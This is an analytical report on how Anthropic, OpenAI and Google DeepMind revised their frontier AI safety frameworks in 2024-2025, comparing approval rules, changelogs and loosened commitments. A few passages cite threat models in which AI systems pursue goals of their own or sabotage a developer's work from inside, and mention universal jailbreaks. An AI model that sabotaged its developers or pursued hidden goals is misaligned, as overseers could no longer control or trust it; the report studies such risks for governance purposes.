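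The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. On 16 September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. The committee, together with the full board, gained explicit authority to delay a model's release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns.

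The route for changing the Preparedness Framework seems to have stayed the same, with more independent reviewers at the end of it. OpenAI announced no new rule for changes, and under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), proposed changes still went from the SAG to leadership, while the committee could review decisions and the board could reverse them. OpenAI did write that the committee would approve an "integrated safety and security framework" with criteria for launching models. That could be read as giving the committee a vote on the framework's text, but the 2025 version suggests otherwise.

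Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had left the board after Altman's return, doubted that independent directors were enough. They wrote in the *Economist* in May 2024 that without external oversight, "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable".

The committee later moved to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, and its remit covers all of OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, joined the committee in September 2026, and Kolter remained chair. Outsiders know much more about the committee's membership than about its decisions. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter declined to say whether it had halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

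## Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 and the three procedures compared

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The seven-page document has no section on how the company may change it. Readers have to piece together the rules for revising it from a few sentences in the introduction, a section headed "Future work" and the blog post that announced the framework.

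The framework sets seven Critical Capability Levels, Google DeepMind's name for capability thresholds, in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. For example, a model reaches one of the cybersecurity levels if it can fully automate opportunistic attacks on organizations with weak defences. The company planned "early warning evaluations", tests designed to show that a model was approaching a level. It also described five levels of protection against theft of a model's weights and four levels of protection against misuse. But it put off deciding which capabilities required which protections, so version 1.0 lacked the link between thresholds and safeguards that was at the core of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks.

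### What Google DeepMind promised about revision

Google DeepMind wrote in the framework's introduction that it "will be reviewed periodically", but did not set an interval for the reviews. It also expected the text "to evolve substantially" as it learned more about the risks and benefits of frontier models. Under "Future work" it added, "we will publish substantive revisions as appropriate".

That last sentence is the only promise to tell the public about a change, and it is loose. It covers only "substantive" changes, and the company decides which changes qualify. "As appropriate" probably means that Google DeepMind would revise the framework when it saw a need and then publish the result, but it could also mean that the company would publish only the revisions it chose to. On either reading, the company could apply new rules for months before it published them.

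Neither the framework nor the announcement identifies anyone who must approve a change. Neither sets a notice period, requires a changelog, promises to keep old versions available or provides for an emergency exception. Because Google DeepMind is part of Google, the final decision might have rested with its own leaders or with executives at the parent company. The acknowledgements credit eight people with developing version 1.0 under the leadership of seven others, including Demis Hassabis, the chief executive. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether those leaders would have to approve version 2.0.

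Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Team, a group of technical researchers, was the likely proposer of revisions. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the team had coordinated the work on the framework and that its remit was to "refine our Framework based on our improved knowledge". Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, described frontier safety as one part of the company's main team on technical approaches to existential risk.

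Google DeepMind aimed to have the framework "implemented by early 2025", which it expected to be well before the risks appeared. The announcement says "fully implemented", while Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported that the company planned to start implementing its tools by 2025. The Frontier Safety Team had already tried out a set of tests on the company's best models. Still, if Google DeepMind had released a model in the autumn of 2024 without running the early warning evaluations, it could have replied that the framework was not yet fully in place. An updated version followed on 4 February 2025, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). Version 1.0 was therefore the current text mainly during the months the company had set aside for implementing it.

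### How the word "exploratory" affects a broken promise

Google DeepMind called the framework "exploratory and based on preliminary research" because the science was young and moving quickly, and existing models could not yet pose the risks it addressed. The company had argued similarly in October 2023, when leading AI companies published their safety policies at the British government's request (UK Government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). Since the risks were not well understood, Google DeepMind (2023) wrote, "policies need flexibility to evolve in light of new evidence". Three days after the framework's release, Lue (2024) repeated in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* that the company expected it to change significantly. It did, and by April 2026 it had reached version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026).

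This is a good reason to expect the contents to change, but a weaker reason for having no change procedure, because a company that expects frequent rewrites has more need to settle who approves them and when the public hears about them. OpenAI also considered its thresholds speculative, yet it set out who would propose, review and decide on changes. In Google DeepMind's defence, it was piloting the framework and could add a procedure once it had seen how the rules worked.

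The label alone does not release a company from a promise. Much of version 1.0, however, consists of aims, and a company that misses an aim has not broken its word. The three companies' rules on how often to test a model show the difference. Each uses effective compute, the measure of training effort that also counts better methods:

- Anthropic wrote that it "will conduct" tests after every fourfold increase.
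- OpenAI wrote that it "will be running" tests as often as needed, including after any increase of more than twofold.
- Google DeepMind wrote that it was "aiming to evaluate" its models after every sixfold increase.

If Google DeepMind had let a model grow eightfold between tests, it would have missed its aim. Then changing "6x" to "8x" in the text would not strictly have loosened the framework, because the old text had not forbidden the longer gap, but most readers would still say that the company had lowered its standards. The same difficulty applies to the safeguards, because the security measures "may be applied" and the deployment measures are "illustrative". Separating the commitments in version 1.0 from the hopes therefore leaves few commitments to track.

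The framework's firmest passage covers a model that triggers the warning tests before its safeguards are ready. Google DeepMind would then pause further development or deployment, or adopt "additional protocols", so that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security or was deployed at that level without appropriate protection against misuse. Knowingly releasing such a model with no extra protection would have broken this promise, even if the framework was exploratory.

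But the additional protocols could include more precise warning tests. If a model triggered the existing tests and staff suspected a false alarm, they could write better tests, find that the model was further from the critical level than it had seemed, and carry on without editing the framework. In the same situation, Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to update the document before it resumed training. Google DeepMind might well have reached the right answer, but readers of the framework would have had no sign that the question had come up.

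Google DeepMind also tested models for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks outside the framework, which listed those areas only as candidates for a later version. It could have stopped those tests without revising version 1.0.

Outside reviewers found the framework unambitious. One titled a post on the Effective Altruism Forum *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* argued that even a highly incomplete and unambitious framework was far better than none. That seems right for revision, because outsiders can compare a published first version, however tentative, with the next one.

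### The internal councils

Google DeepMind had bodies that reviewed safety decisions. The oldest was the Responsibility and Safety Council, which by October 2023 had met regularly for more than five years. Senior leaders from across the company served on it in rotation. They read a model's ethics and safety assessment and its test results, then recommended whether work on the model should continue and under what conditions.

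A separate AGI Safety Council dealt with extreme risks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's.) A month before the framework came out, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* that both councils could steer safety research and request new work. For instance, reviews of early models that handled both images and text had prompted staff to develop better tests for discriminatory bias. Google also had a Responsible AI Council, which included senior executives and assessed new or high-risk issues in developing and releasing models.

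The Responsibility and Safety Council's exact power is unclear. In 2023 Google DeepMind said that the council made recommendations. *Imagen 3*, an August 2024 technical report on an image generator, says the council reviews a model before launch "to make release decisions". The council may have gained authority in between, or one of the descriptions may be imprecise.

Google DeepMind did not give any of these councils a role in changing the framework, and neither the framework nor its announcement mentions them. The councils may have discussed version 1.0 before its release, and their leaders probably knew it well. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a later page on the company's website, Helen King co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council and Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council. The framework's acknowledgements list both among the people who led its development,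 but that did not mean their councils had to approve changes to it. As late as April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described the AGI Safety Council as making recommendations on safety measures.

In its 2023 submission to the British government, Google DeepMind outlined a possible system in which staff who wanted to relax a model's safeguards could ask an expert committee for approval. The committee would have ruled on individual models, not on the wording of the policy, and version 1.0 of the framework does not include it.

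### The three procedures at the end of May 2024

All three companies were then still using their first frameworks. Anthropic did not replace version 1.0 of its policy until 15 October 2024. The table sets out what each company had promised, which may differ from what it did.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposer | Not specified | The Preparedness team or any other team | The Frontier Safety Team has the job of refining the framework |
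| Approver | Board of directors | Chief executive or a designated person, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | Not specified |
| Outside body consulted | Long-Term Benefit Trust, without a veto | None | None required |
| Public notice | Before the change takes effect, with no minimum period | None promised | "Substantive revisions", "as appropriate" |
| Changelog | Updates must be "noted", with no set level of detail | None promised to the public | None promised |
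| Archive | None promised | None promised to the public; internal records | None promised |
| Emergency exception | Substantial loosening possible, in consultation with governments | Fast track for urgent risks | None |
| Scheduled review | No fixed date; some test results require an update | No fixed date; monthly reports can propose changes | "Periodically", with no interval |

OpenAI's column leaves out the board's Safety and Security Committee, which was only days old. The committee's 90-day review came with no commitment to repeat it, and OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) describes the committee's work as oversight of major model releases.

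Of the three companies, only Anthropic had both a formal approval rule and a public notice rule for revisions. OpenAI described its internal decisions in the most detail but did not promise to tell the public about them. Google DeepMind promised to publish at least some revisions but named no one who had to approve them.

Suppose each company had decided to double the interval between its tests. Anthropic would have had to put the new interval in its policy before using it. At OpenAI, the proposal might have received closer scrutiny than at the other two companies, but the public might never have heard of it. At Google DeepMind, the Frontier Safety Team would presumably have drafted the new wording, someone would have approved it, and the company would have published it if it considered the change substantive.

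For outsiders trying to detect a loosened policy, a promise to give notice of changes is more useful than a description of who must approve them, because it is far easier to check. If Anthropic had lengthened the gap between tests without amending its policy, a later safety report giving the test dates could have exposed the breach. But no public document would have shown whether the directors had really discussed the change before approving it.

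None of the companies promised the public an archive, so readers depended on outside collections such as AGORA. AGORA's entry for version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) marks the document as defunct.

The lack of fixed review dates also made it harder to hold the companies to account. Google DeepMind's "periodically" could mean every six months or every three years, so no outsider could have shown that a review was overdue.

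Google DeepMind thanked METR for its advice on version 1.0, as Anthropic had in its first policy, but neither company promised to consult METR again before making changes.

Google DeepMind included no emergency exception, but it had little need for one because it had told readers to expect substantial changes.

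## Anthropic's revisions from October 2024 to May 2025

Anthropic replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a rewritten version 2.0 on 15 October 2024, about thirteen months after publishing the original. The 2023 text sorted models into levels and attached duties to each level, whereas version 2.0 pairs Capability Thresholds with Required Safeguards and uses "ASL" only for the safeguards. Few sentences kept the same wording or position, so anyone checking a 2023 promise had to search for it by subject. Anthropic made two shorter revisions in 2025, version 2.1 on 31 March and version 2.2 on 14 May. Eight days after version 2.2, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards.

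### The 2023 promises and their replacements

The table compares the main commitments in Anthropic's 2023 text with those in the October 2024 version. The last column shows whether the changelog or the launch announcement mentioned each change. General phrases such as "a number of changes" do not count as a mention, because readers could not use them to find a specific change.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Result | Mentioned? |
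| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time between tests | Three months | Six months of accumulated improvements | Loosened | Yes |
| Tests during a training run | After each fourfold increase in effective compute | No general rule | Loosened | No |
| Autonomous replication | Passing half the sample tasks requires ASL-3 | A checkpoint that prompts more testing | Loosened | Yes |
| Help with cyberattacks | Among the misuse risks that can require ASL-3 | On a watch list, with no threshold | Loosened | No |
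| Automating AI research | Appears only in a guess about ASL-4 | A threshold requiring at least ASL-3 security | Tightened | Yes |
| Distillation attacks | Monitoring at ASL-2 | No commitment | Loosened | Yes |
| Details of ASL-3 safeguards | Specific measures | General standards | Loosened in places | In general terms |
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training and hold the model back | Interim measures can stand in for ASL-3 | Loosened | No |
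| Defining the next level | ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model | ASL-4 thresholds to follow, with no deadline tied to training | Loosened | No |
| Money for a pause | Manage finances to support one | No commitment | Loosened | No |
| Emergency exception | A reckless bad actor, with governments consulted | Any rival that passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Loosened | No |
| Reports on implementation | Quarterly, to the board and the Trust | Regular, to the board | Loosened | No |
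| Outside review of compliance | None | About once a year | Tightened | No |
| Record of changes | Updates "noted" | "Any differences" go in a changelog | Tightened | No |

When Anthropic recorded a loosening, it usually gave a reason. Under the 2023 rule, a model that passed half of the sample autonomy tasks needed ASL-3 safeguards. In version 2.0, the same level of ability is a checkpoint. Anthropic does more testing when a model reaches it, and aims to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place by then. In the changelog, Anthropic explains that it had wanted some threshold while it studied the threat, and that it no longer believed these abilities called for ASL-3. Readers can see both rules and the argument for the change.

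The entry on distillation is harder to find because it sits under a heading that begins "Clarified", where someone skimming the list would not expect a deleted commitment. Anthropic had promised to monitor at ASL-2 for distillation attacks, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a copy on the answers. It dropped the promise for the plausible reason that models at that level could not yet do catastrophic harm.

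One entry covers the rewriting of the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic described as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", but does not list the many deletions this involved. The 2023 policy required the company to keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days, whereas version 2.0 mentions "any necessary retention of logs". Anthropic also removed a promise to exchange information about vulnerabilities and incidents with other AI developers.

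The standard for red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, also changed. The 2023 version required that the experts fail to extract information that "significantly enables catastrophic misuse". Version 2.0 requires that attackers be highly unlikely to consistently obtain information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe "relative to other available tools". If those tools include other companies' chatbots, a rival's weak safeguards would make the test easier for Anthropic to pass. Readers can learn from the changelog that specifics were removed, but they have to compare the two versions to find out which.

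### Loosenings missing from the changelog

The most important omission from the October changelog may be the change on cyberattacks, since the word "cyber" does not appear in it. The 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, and it named cyber risks as an area to test alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Version 2.0 has a misuse threshold for CBRN weapons only. It lists "Cyber Operations" among the abilities that need investigation and "may require stronger safeguards". If a model made it much easier for criminals to shut down power grids, the 2023 wording would have required ASL-3 safeguards. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to test for the ability, consult experts and document notable results, but it did not have to strengthen the safeguards.

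The promise to manage finances so that the company could afford a pause also vanished without a mention. Anthropic kept some practical preparation. It would write procedures for pausing training, run exercises and "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. None of that requires the company to keep enough money to stop. Outsiders could never have checked Anthropic's finances against the promise, but they could have quoted it if the company had later pleaded that a pause was unaffordable. (The pause commitment itself lasted until 2026, when version 3.0 dropped it, as GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted.)

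Version 2.0 still required Anthropic to pause training in some cases. If a model needed ASL-3 security and the company did not have it, Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater ability until it did. But for the model it already had, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could now approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance" as ASL-3 but were faster or simpler, such as blocking some responses or moving the model's weights to an isolated network. They had to share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The 2023 text allowed no such substitutes before a release, so the change counts as a loosening, although a lenient reader might call the two standards equal. The summary at the front of version 2.0 refers to reducing "interim risk" but does not show that the option was new.

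The RSO no longer had to send the Trust a quarterly report on how the policy was working. Under version 2.0, reports of noncompliance go to the board, and the Trust receives the company's reports on each model's abilities and safeguards. These are useful but need not show whether staff followed the rules. Anthropic's changelog described the revisions to this part of the policy as "expanding the duties" of the RSO.

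Anthropic also left some improvements out of the changelog, including the new yearly third-party review of whether the company had followed its procedures. It therefore seems more likely that someone was summarizing a long rewrite than hiding the bad news, but a reader who relied on the changelog would have missed the changes either way.

### The footnote about rival developers

Version 1.0 contained an emergency exception and a statement that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse Anthropic's own. Version 2.0 dropped both passages and replaced the exception with a footnote to the rule on policy changes.

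| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose conduct matters | A "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state | Any other actor at the frontier of AI |
| Danger | Imminent global catastrophe, in a situation where AI helps the defence | "A serious risk for the world", to which Anthropic would add little |
| What Anthropic may do | Substantially loosen its restrictions | Lower the Required Safeguards |
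| Role of governments | Anthropic must consult them | Anthropic lobbies the US government to regulate |
| What the public hears | The case for the change, as far as possible | An acknowledgement of the overall risk from AI, including Anthropic's |

The footnote applies when another developer has passed a Capability Threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards. An ordinary commercial competitor could meet that description. If a competitor released a poorly protected model that helped novices make biological weapons, Anthropic could argue that its own model made the world only slightly more dangerous and reduce its safeguards accordingly.

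Two things limit the footnote. Anthropic attached it to the change procedure, so lowering a safeguard would seem to require the board's approval and a changelog entry. The company also measures help with CBRN weapons against the online resources available in 2023, so rivals' later models can affect only what Anthropic does after a model crosses that threshold, not whether the model crosses it.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) discussed the footnote on the day Anthropic published version 2.0 and printed the old and new passages one after the other. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the blog AI Lab Watch, thought the underlying idea was fine. He argued that a careful developer might reduce total danger by continuing to compete, even if it added considerable risk of its own. But he wanted Anthropic to give a much louder warning if it ever used the exception, for instance by publishing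 the number of deaths it expected to cause each year.

In February 2026 Holden Karnofsky, by then leading the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, cited this history to defend another change. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the policy had "always" contained a warning that Anthropic might revise away key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is true of version 2.0 and its successors, but version 1.0 allowed for a reckless bad actor on the verge of causing a catastrophe, which is much rarer than a competitor with weaker rules.

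### "Any differences" and "the most notable changes"

Anthropic also rewrote the change procedure. The chief executive and the RSO propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Trust. The company updates the public text before the change takes effect and must "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log", which, read literally, requires a complete list. In version 1.0, Anthropic had said only that updates would be "noted", so the new wording was a clear improvement for outsiders.

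The new clause also gave management more control by having two executives, the CEO and the RSO, propose all changes, whether they loosened the rules or tightened them. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became RSO on the day of the rewrite. The board's duty to consult the Trust changed slightly too. In 2023 the board was to approve updates "following" consultation with the Trust. The later text says "in consultation with" the Trust, which no longer makes clear that the board must consult the trustees before approving a change.

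The same document ends with a changelog that Anthropic introduced as covering "the most notable changes", although five pages earlier it had promised to record any differences. Anthropic can fairly reply that it adopted version 2.0 under the old clause, which set no level of detail, and that the stricter duty began with the next revision. It is still odd that the document introducing the new standard did not meet it, and odder that the changelog does not mention the new standard.

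Under a footnote, Anthropic follows the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive where the policy is "unintentionally ambiguous", and aims to clarify the wording in the next update. An interpretation could therefore govern the company's conduct for months before the policy was updated, and Anthropic would not have to record it in the changelog in the meantime.

### Tests the board no longer approved

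The 2023 policy included a sample autonomy test, and changing it arguably required a board vote. Version 2.0 contains no such test. Anthropic explained in the changelog that its best tests changed so often that the new approach was more practical "than to have our Board of Directors pre-approve evaluations".

The new approach works as follows:

1. Staff check whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one they tested fully. It is if effective compute has grown fourfold or six months of other improvements have accumulated.
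2. If so, they choose and run suitable tests. They also set out the likeliest ways in which someone could cause harm with the model.
3. They write a Capability Report arguing that the model is far enough below each threshold.
4. The chief executive and the RSO decide whether the argument succeeds.
5. Before releasing the model, they send the decision and the report to the board and the Trust.
6. Anthropic publishes a summary when it releases the model.

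In the false alarm described earlier, where a model passed tasks that proved too easy, the 2023 policy required training to stay paused until the board had approved new tests and Anthropic had amended the public text. Under version 2.0, staff could replace the tasks and explain why in the Capability Report. The directors would be told but would not vote. Because the policy itself would not change, an outsider comparing versions would not see that the tasks had been replaced.

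The new method shifted the burden of proof in the public's favour. In 2023, safeguards tightened when a model passed a test. Now Anthropic has to show that a model is safely below a threshold or treat it as having crossed. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy requires stronger safeguards even where the company has "not yet determined" that a model is far enough below a threshold. Claude Opus 4 received ASL-3 safeguards on that basis in May 2025, when it was still unclear whether the model had crossed the threshold. Under a fixed passing mark, it might have been released without them.

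The same people judge the argument and propose changes to the policy, and one of them runs the business that wants to release the model. Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic could not work out every safeguard in advance. But he concluded that procedural checks now mattered far more, and that the procedure was little more than a decision by the chief executive and the RSO. He would have added strong outside audits.

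### The lapses Anthropic admitted

Along with version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed version 1.0. It reported four lapses:

- The latest round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Version 2.0 doubled the interval.
- Staff had replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy. Version 2.0 has no sample tasks.
- Some tests omitted basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try repeatedly and keeping the best answer, or prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic began to track these gaps, and version 2.0 sets a short list of minimum preparations.
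- In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer. Version 2.0 drops the buffer.

In three of the four cases, the new policy relaxed or removed the rule that Anthropic had broken. This pattern is equally consistent with a company correcting bad rules and with one removing awkward ones. The explanations favour the first reading at least in part, but they come from Anthropic itself. It said that nobody could yet predict such a buffer with confidence, and that the three extra days had produced better tests.

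Outsiders had little chance of catching most of these lapses. The exception was the replaced tasks, which Stein-Perlman had raised with Anthropic before the review appeared. He thought the company's account of them was still wrong. As he read version 1.0, a model that passed half of the five tasks would have been ASL-3, but Anthropic had treated that score as only a warning level, or "yellow line", in its report on Claude 3 Opus.

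In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee who had worked on the update answered that "yellow line" was just the company's internal name for the score at which it could no longer rule out danger. Another commenter checked the 2023 wording and concluded that the threshold applied to a whole class of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and that the five in the appendix were only examples. Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, although the five tasks seemed a poor choice for an early warning. Stein-Perlman, who knew these documents as well as almost anyone outside the companies, had misread a confusingly written rule. He withdrew the criticism and apologized.

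The same exchange covered the missing test techniques. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models' capabilities, but Stein-Perlman quoted an earlier company report in which the testers expected that they had "substantially under-elicited capabilities". The employee agreed that the shortfall was significant, but said the models were so far below the thresholds that better techniques would not have put them over.

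### What readers caught in October 2024

Stein-Perlman's post shows how much a well-informed reader could find within hours. He noticed that the new testing schedule depends on a preliminary check that Anthropic makes "routinely", a word the policy does not define. If the company checked a model after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, it could pass the six-month mark without starting a full assessment. The employee replied that the policy already committed Anthropic to a full assessment at least every six months. Other readers agreed that Anthropic surely intended this, but were not convinced that the text guaranteed it.

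In 2023 Anthropic said it would publish a fuller list of its ASL-2 security measures once a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, came out. RAND published the report in May 2024, but Stein-Perlman wrote that Anthropic never published the list. Version 2.0 does not mention it. Stein-Perlman praised the detailed account Anthropic posted of its planned ASL-3 safeguards, though Anthropic described those plans as non-binding.

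SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, judged the new policy weaker and vaguer than the old one. It mainly objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and measures with descriptions of what it hoped to detect and achieve. Commenters under Stein-Perlman's post accepted some of this criticism. One commenter agreed that the threshold for autonomy had risen a great deal and that the rules for releasing an ASL-3 model had weakened, but did not agree that the security standard had weakened.

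Much of the disagreement was about how much precise rules matter. Stein-Perlman applied what he called the LeCun test, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher sceptical of catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would still restrain a company whose leaders did not share Anthropic's worries. He thought version 2.0 would fail, especially on security. Another commenter pointed out that the new text was more exact about which attackers the company had to keep out, and that this mattered more than a list of tools. Stein-Perlman came to agree. He decided that committing to particular measures in advance would waste effort, because nobody yet knew which ones would work best.

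His post does not discuss the dropped promise on finances, the interim measures or the end of the quarterly reports to the Trust. It quotes the new line on cyber operations but doesn't mention that cyber risks could previously have required ASL-3. He called his points initial reactions, so the omissions are understandable. But someone who read both the changelog and the best same-day commentary would still have missed several changes that loosened the policy.

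### Version 2.1 and the promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. In version 2.0 it replaced that commitment with a statement that it "will update this policy" with thresholds for ASL-4, and a promise to check a model against them before release. Anthropic did not mention in the changelog or the announcement that it had moved the deadline from training to release and replaced tests with thresholds.

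Anthropic recorded the change five and a half months later, in the changelog for version 2.1. It wrote that it was dropping the promise to have tests for each level ready by the time it built models at the level below. Its reason was that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so a model might be close to a serious threshold in biology but far from one in AI research. Anthropic would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

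By the standard used here, Anthropic did not record the loosening in October 2024 but did in March 2025. The March 2025 entry is candid, but few people were likely to see it. On its website, Anthropic summarized version 2.1 as "minor updates" that clarified which thresholds needed more than ASL-3. The summary mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the one it replaced. Anthropic published no redline of version 2.1.

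The issue became public on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. A journalist asked why the company was treating a model as ASL-3 when its policy still did not define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed the meaning of the levels. That revision had also dropped the promise, but its changelog did not mention this. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define thresholds for ASL-4. The journalist answered that the 2023 promise had covered the tests as well, and added a note that a document linked from Anthropic's website discussed the change.

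Both sides had a point. Version 2.1 introduced a threshold, called CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic expected it to require ASL-4 safeguards. But the policy contained no tests for that threshold, and Anthropic said it would explain the safeguards "in a future update". It is also debatable whether the old promise would have applied, because Anthropic had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold requiring ASL-3 safeguards. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change its commitments whenever it liked, citing the rule that changes must be proposed by the chief executive and the RSO and approved by the board, in consultation with the Trust. As far as the public documents show, the company followed that rule. But the journalist's objection was that a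 commitment means little if a company can retreat from it without public scrutiny.

Version 2.1 was the first revision to which the duty to record "any differences" clearly applied, and Anthropic again listed only the "key changes". A comparison with version 2.0 turns up others:

- Version 2.0 defined one AI research threshold as the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work, "as assessed by performance on representative tasks". Version 2.1 drops the last phrase, so Anthropic may rely on other kinds of evidence. In February 2026 the company wrote that ruling out this threshold required judgments "more subjective than we would like".
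- Version 2.0 promised that when models reached the autonomy checkpoint, Anthropic would update its list of thresholds to consider new risks. In version 2.1 that step is gone from the checkpoint, though the general commitment to reconsider thresholds partly replaces it.
- In one passage, "Capability Report" became "Safeguards Report", which corrected an obvious slip.

None of these edits is alarming. On a literal reading of its own clause, though, Anthropic should have listed all three.

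The changelog did mention another change, but described it only as "additional detail", which doesn't show whether the requirements had become stricter or looser. Version 2.0 had a single threshold for AI research, which a model crossed by either automating an entry-level researcher's work or dramatically speeding up AI progress. In both cases, Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security and expected to need more, enough to stop theft by states. In version 2.1, Anthropic split the threshold in two and raised the minimum for dramatic acceleration to ASL-4 security. For automating entry-level work, it still required ASL-3 security but no longer expected to need more, although it firmly promised a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own.

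### Version 2.2 and employees who can reach the weights

Version 2.2, Anthropic's final revision before the release of Claude Opus 4, changed one footnote to the ASL-3 security standard. The main text lists the people who should not be able to steal a model's weights, including criminal groups, corporate spies and "internal employees". In the earlier footnote, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In the new one, it limited the promise to "basic" insider risk, which excludes risk from anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

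The main text still says "internal employees", so a reader who skipped the footnote would think the standard covered all of them. The new definitions also overlap. An employee who has no access today but could ask for it tomorrow seems to fit both the group the standard covers and the group it leaves out.

Anthropic documented this change better than any of its earlier ones. It published a redline, a changelog entry that set the old exclusion beside the new one, and its reasoning. It argued that the danger at the CBRN threshold came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any question) than from theft by one of a few employees. At the threshold for automating entry-level research, it said, the main danger was that AI systems might sabotage the company's work from inside,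 which did not require theft. On its website, however, the company called the change "a minor revision".

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the change was minor. On 23 May, nine days after the change and one day after the release, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its security requirements. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees could reach systems that process weights. If they included everyone who worked with the weights directly, the exclusion might cover much of the technical staff. The exclusion might also weaken protection against outsiders, since criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account.

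Greenblatt also disputed the reasons, arguing that a valuable model might attract thieves who had no interest in weapons and then spread widely. A less careful developer could steal a model capable of research and use it to speed up its own work. ASL-3 security also had to suffice until a model reached the next threshold, which Anthropic had set very high. Together, the two spring revisions lowered the security required for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. In October 2024 Anthropic had expected such a model to need protection against theft by states. By mid-May 2025 it needed only ASL-3 security, which no longer had to stop an employee with access to the weights. The two changelog entries are six weeks apart, and neither shows this combined effect.

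Greenblatt was also concerned about the timing. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing the safeguards before any model needed them, because it expected that one soon would. Greenblatt asked why Anthropic lowered the standard a week before the release if its preparations already met the old one. Anthropic might have been in breach of its policy until it changed the footnote, though he also listed innocent explanations. The company might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or it might have kept the weights only in secure storage until the new text took effect. He also gave the company credit for the updates page and the redline, and considered most other companies' safety policies worse.

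Anyone who opened the redline could easily see that Anthropic had loosened the standard. In its public account, Anthropic explained why the lower standard was adequate but did not say whether it had met the higher one on 13 May.

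## The OpenAI and Google DeepMind revisions of 2025

Google DeepMind replaced its first framework on 4 February 2025 and its second on 22 September. OpenAI replaced the Beta of its Preparedness Framework with version 2 on 15 April. OpenAI published a changelog, which it had never promised to do, but the new document has no link to the Beta. Google DeepMind linked to its old versions but left readers to work out the differences.

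### OpenAI's twelve changes

OpenAI introduced its changelog with "Key changes include", so it did not claim the list was complete. Four of the twelve entries begin with "Clarify". The last column of the table comes from comparing version 2 with the Beta.

| Entry | OpenAI's description | Main effect on the Beta's commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Clarifies how capabilities, risks and safeguards relate | Mostly explanation |
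| 2 | Defines "High" and "Critical", removes "low" and "medium" | Ends the "medium" limit on releases |
| 3 | Gives five criteria for tracking a capability | Narrows what OpenAI will track |
| 4 | Drops persuasion, moves nuclear and radiological risks to research | Loosened, as stated |
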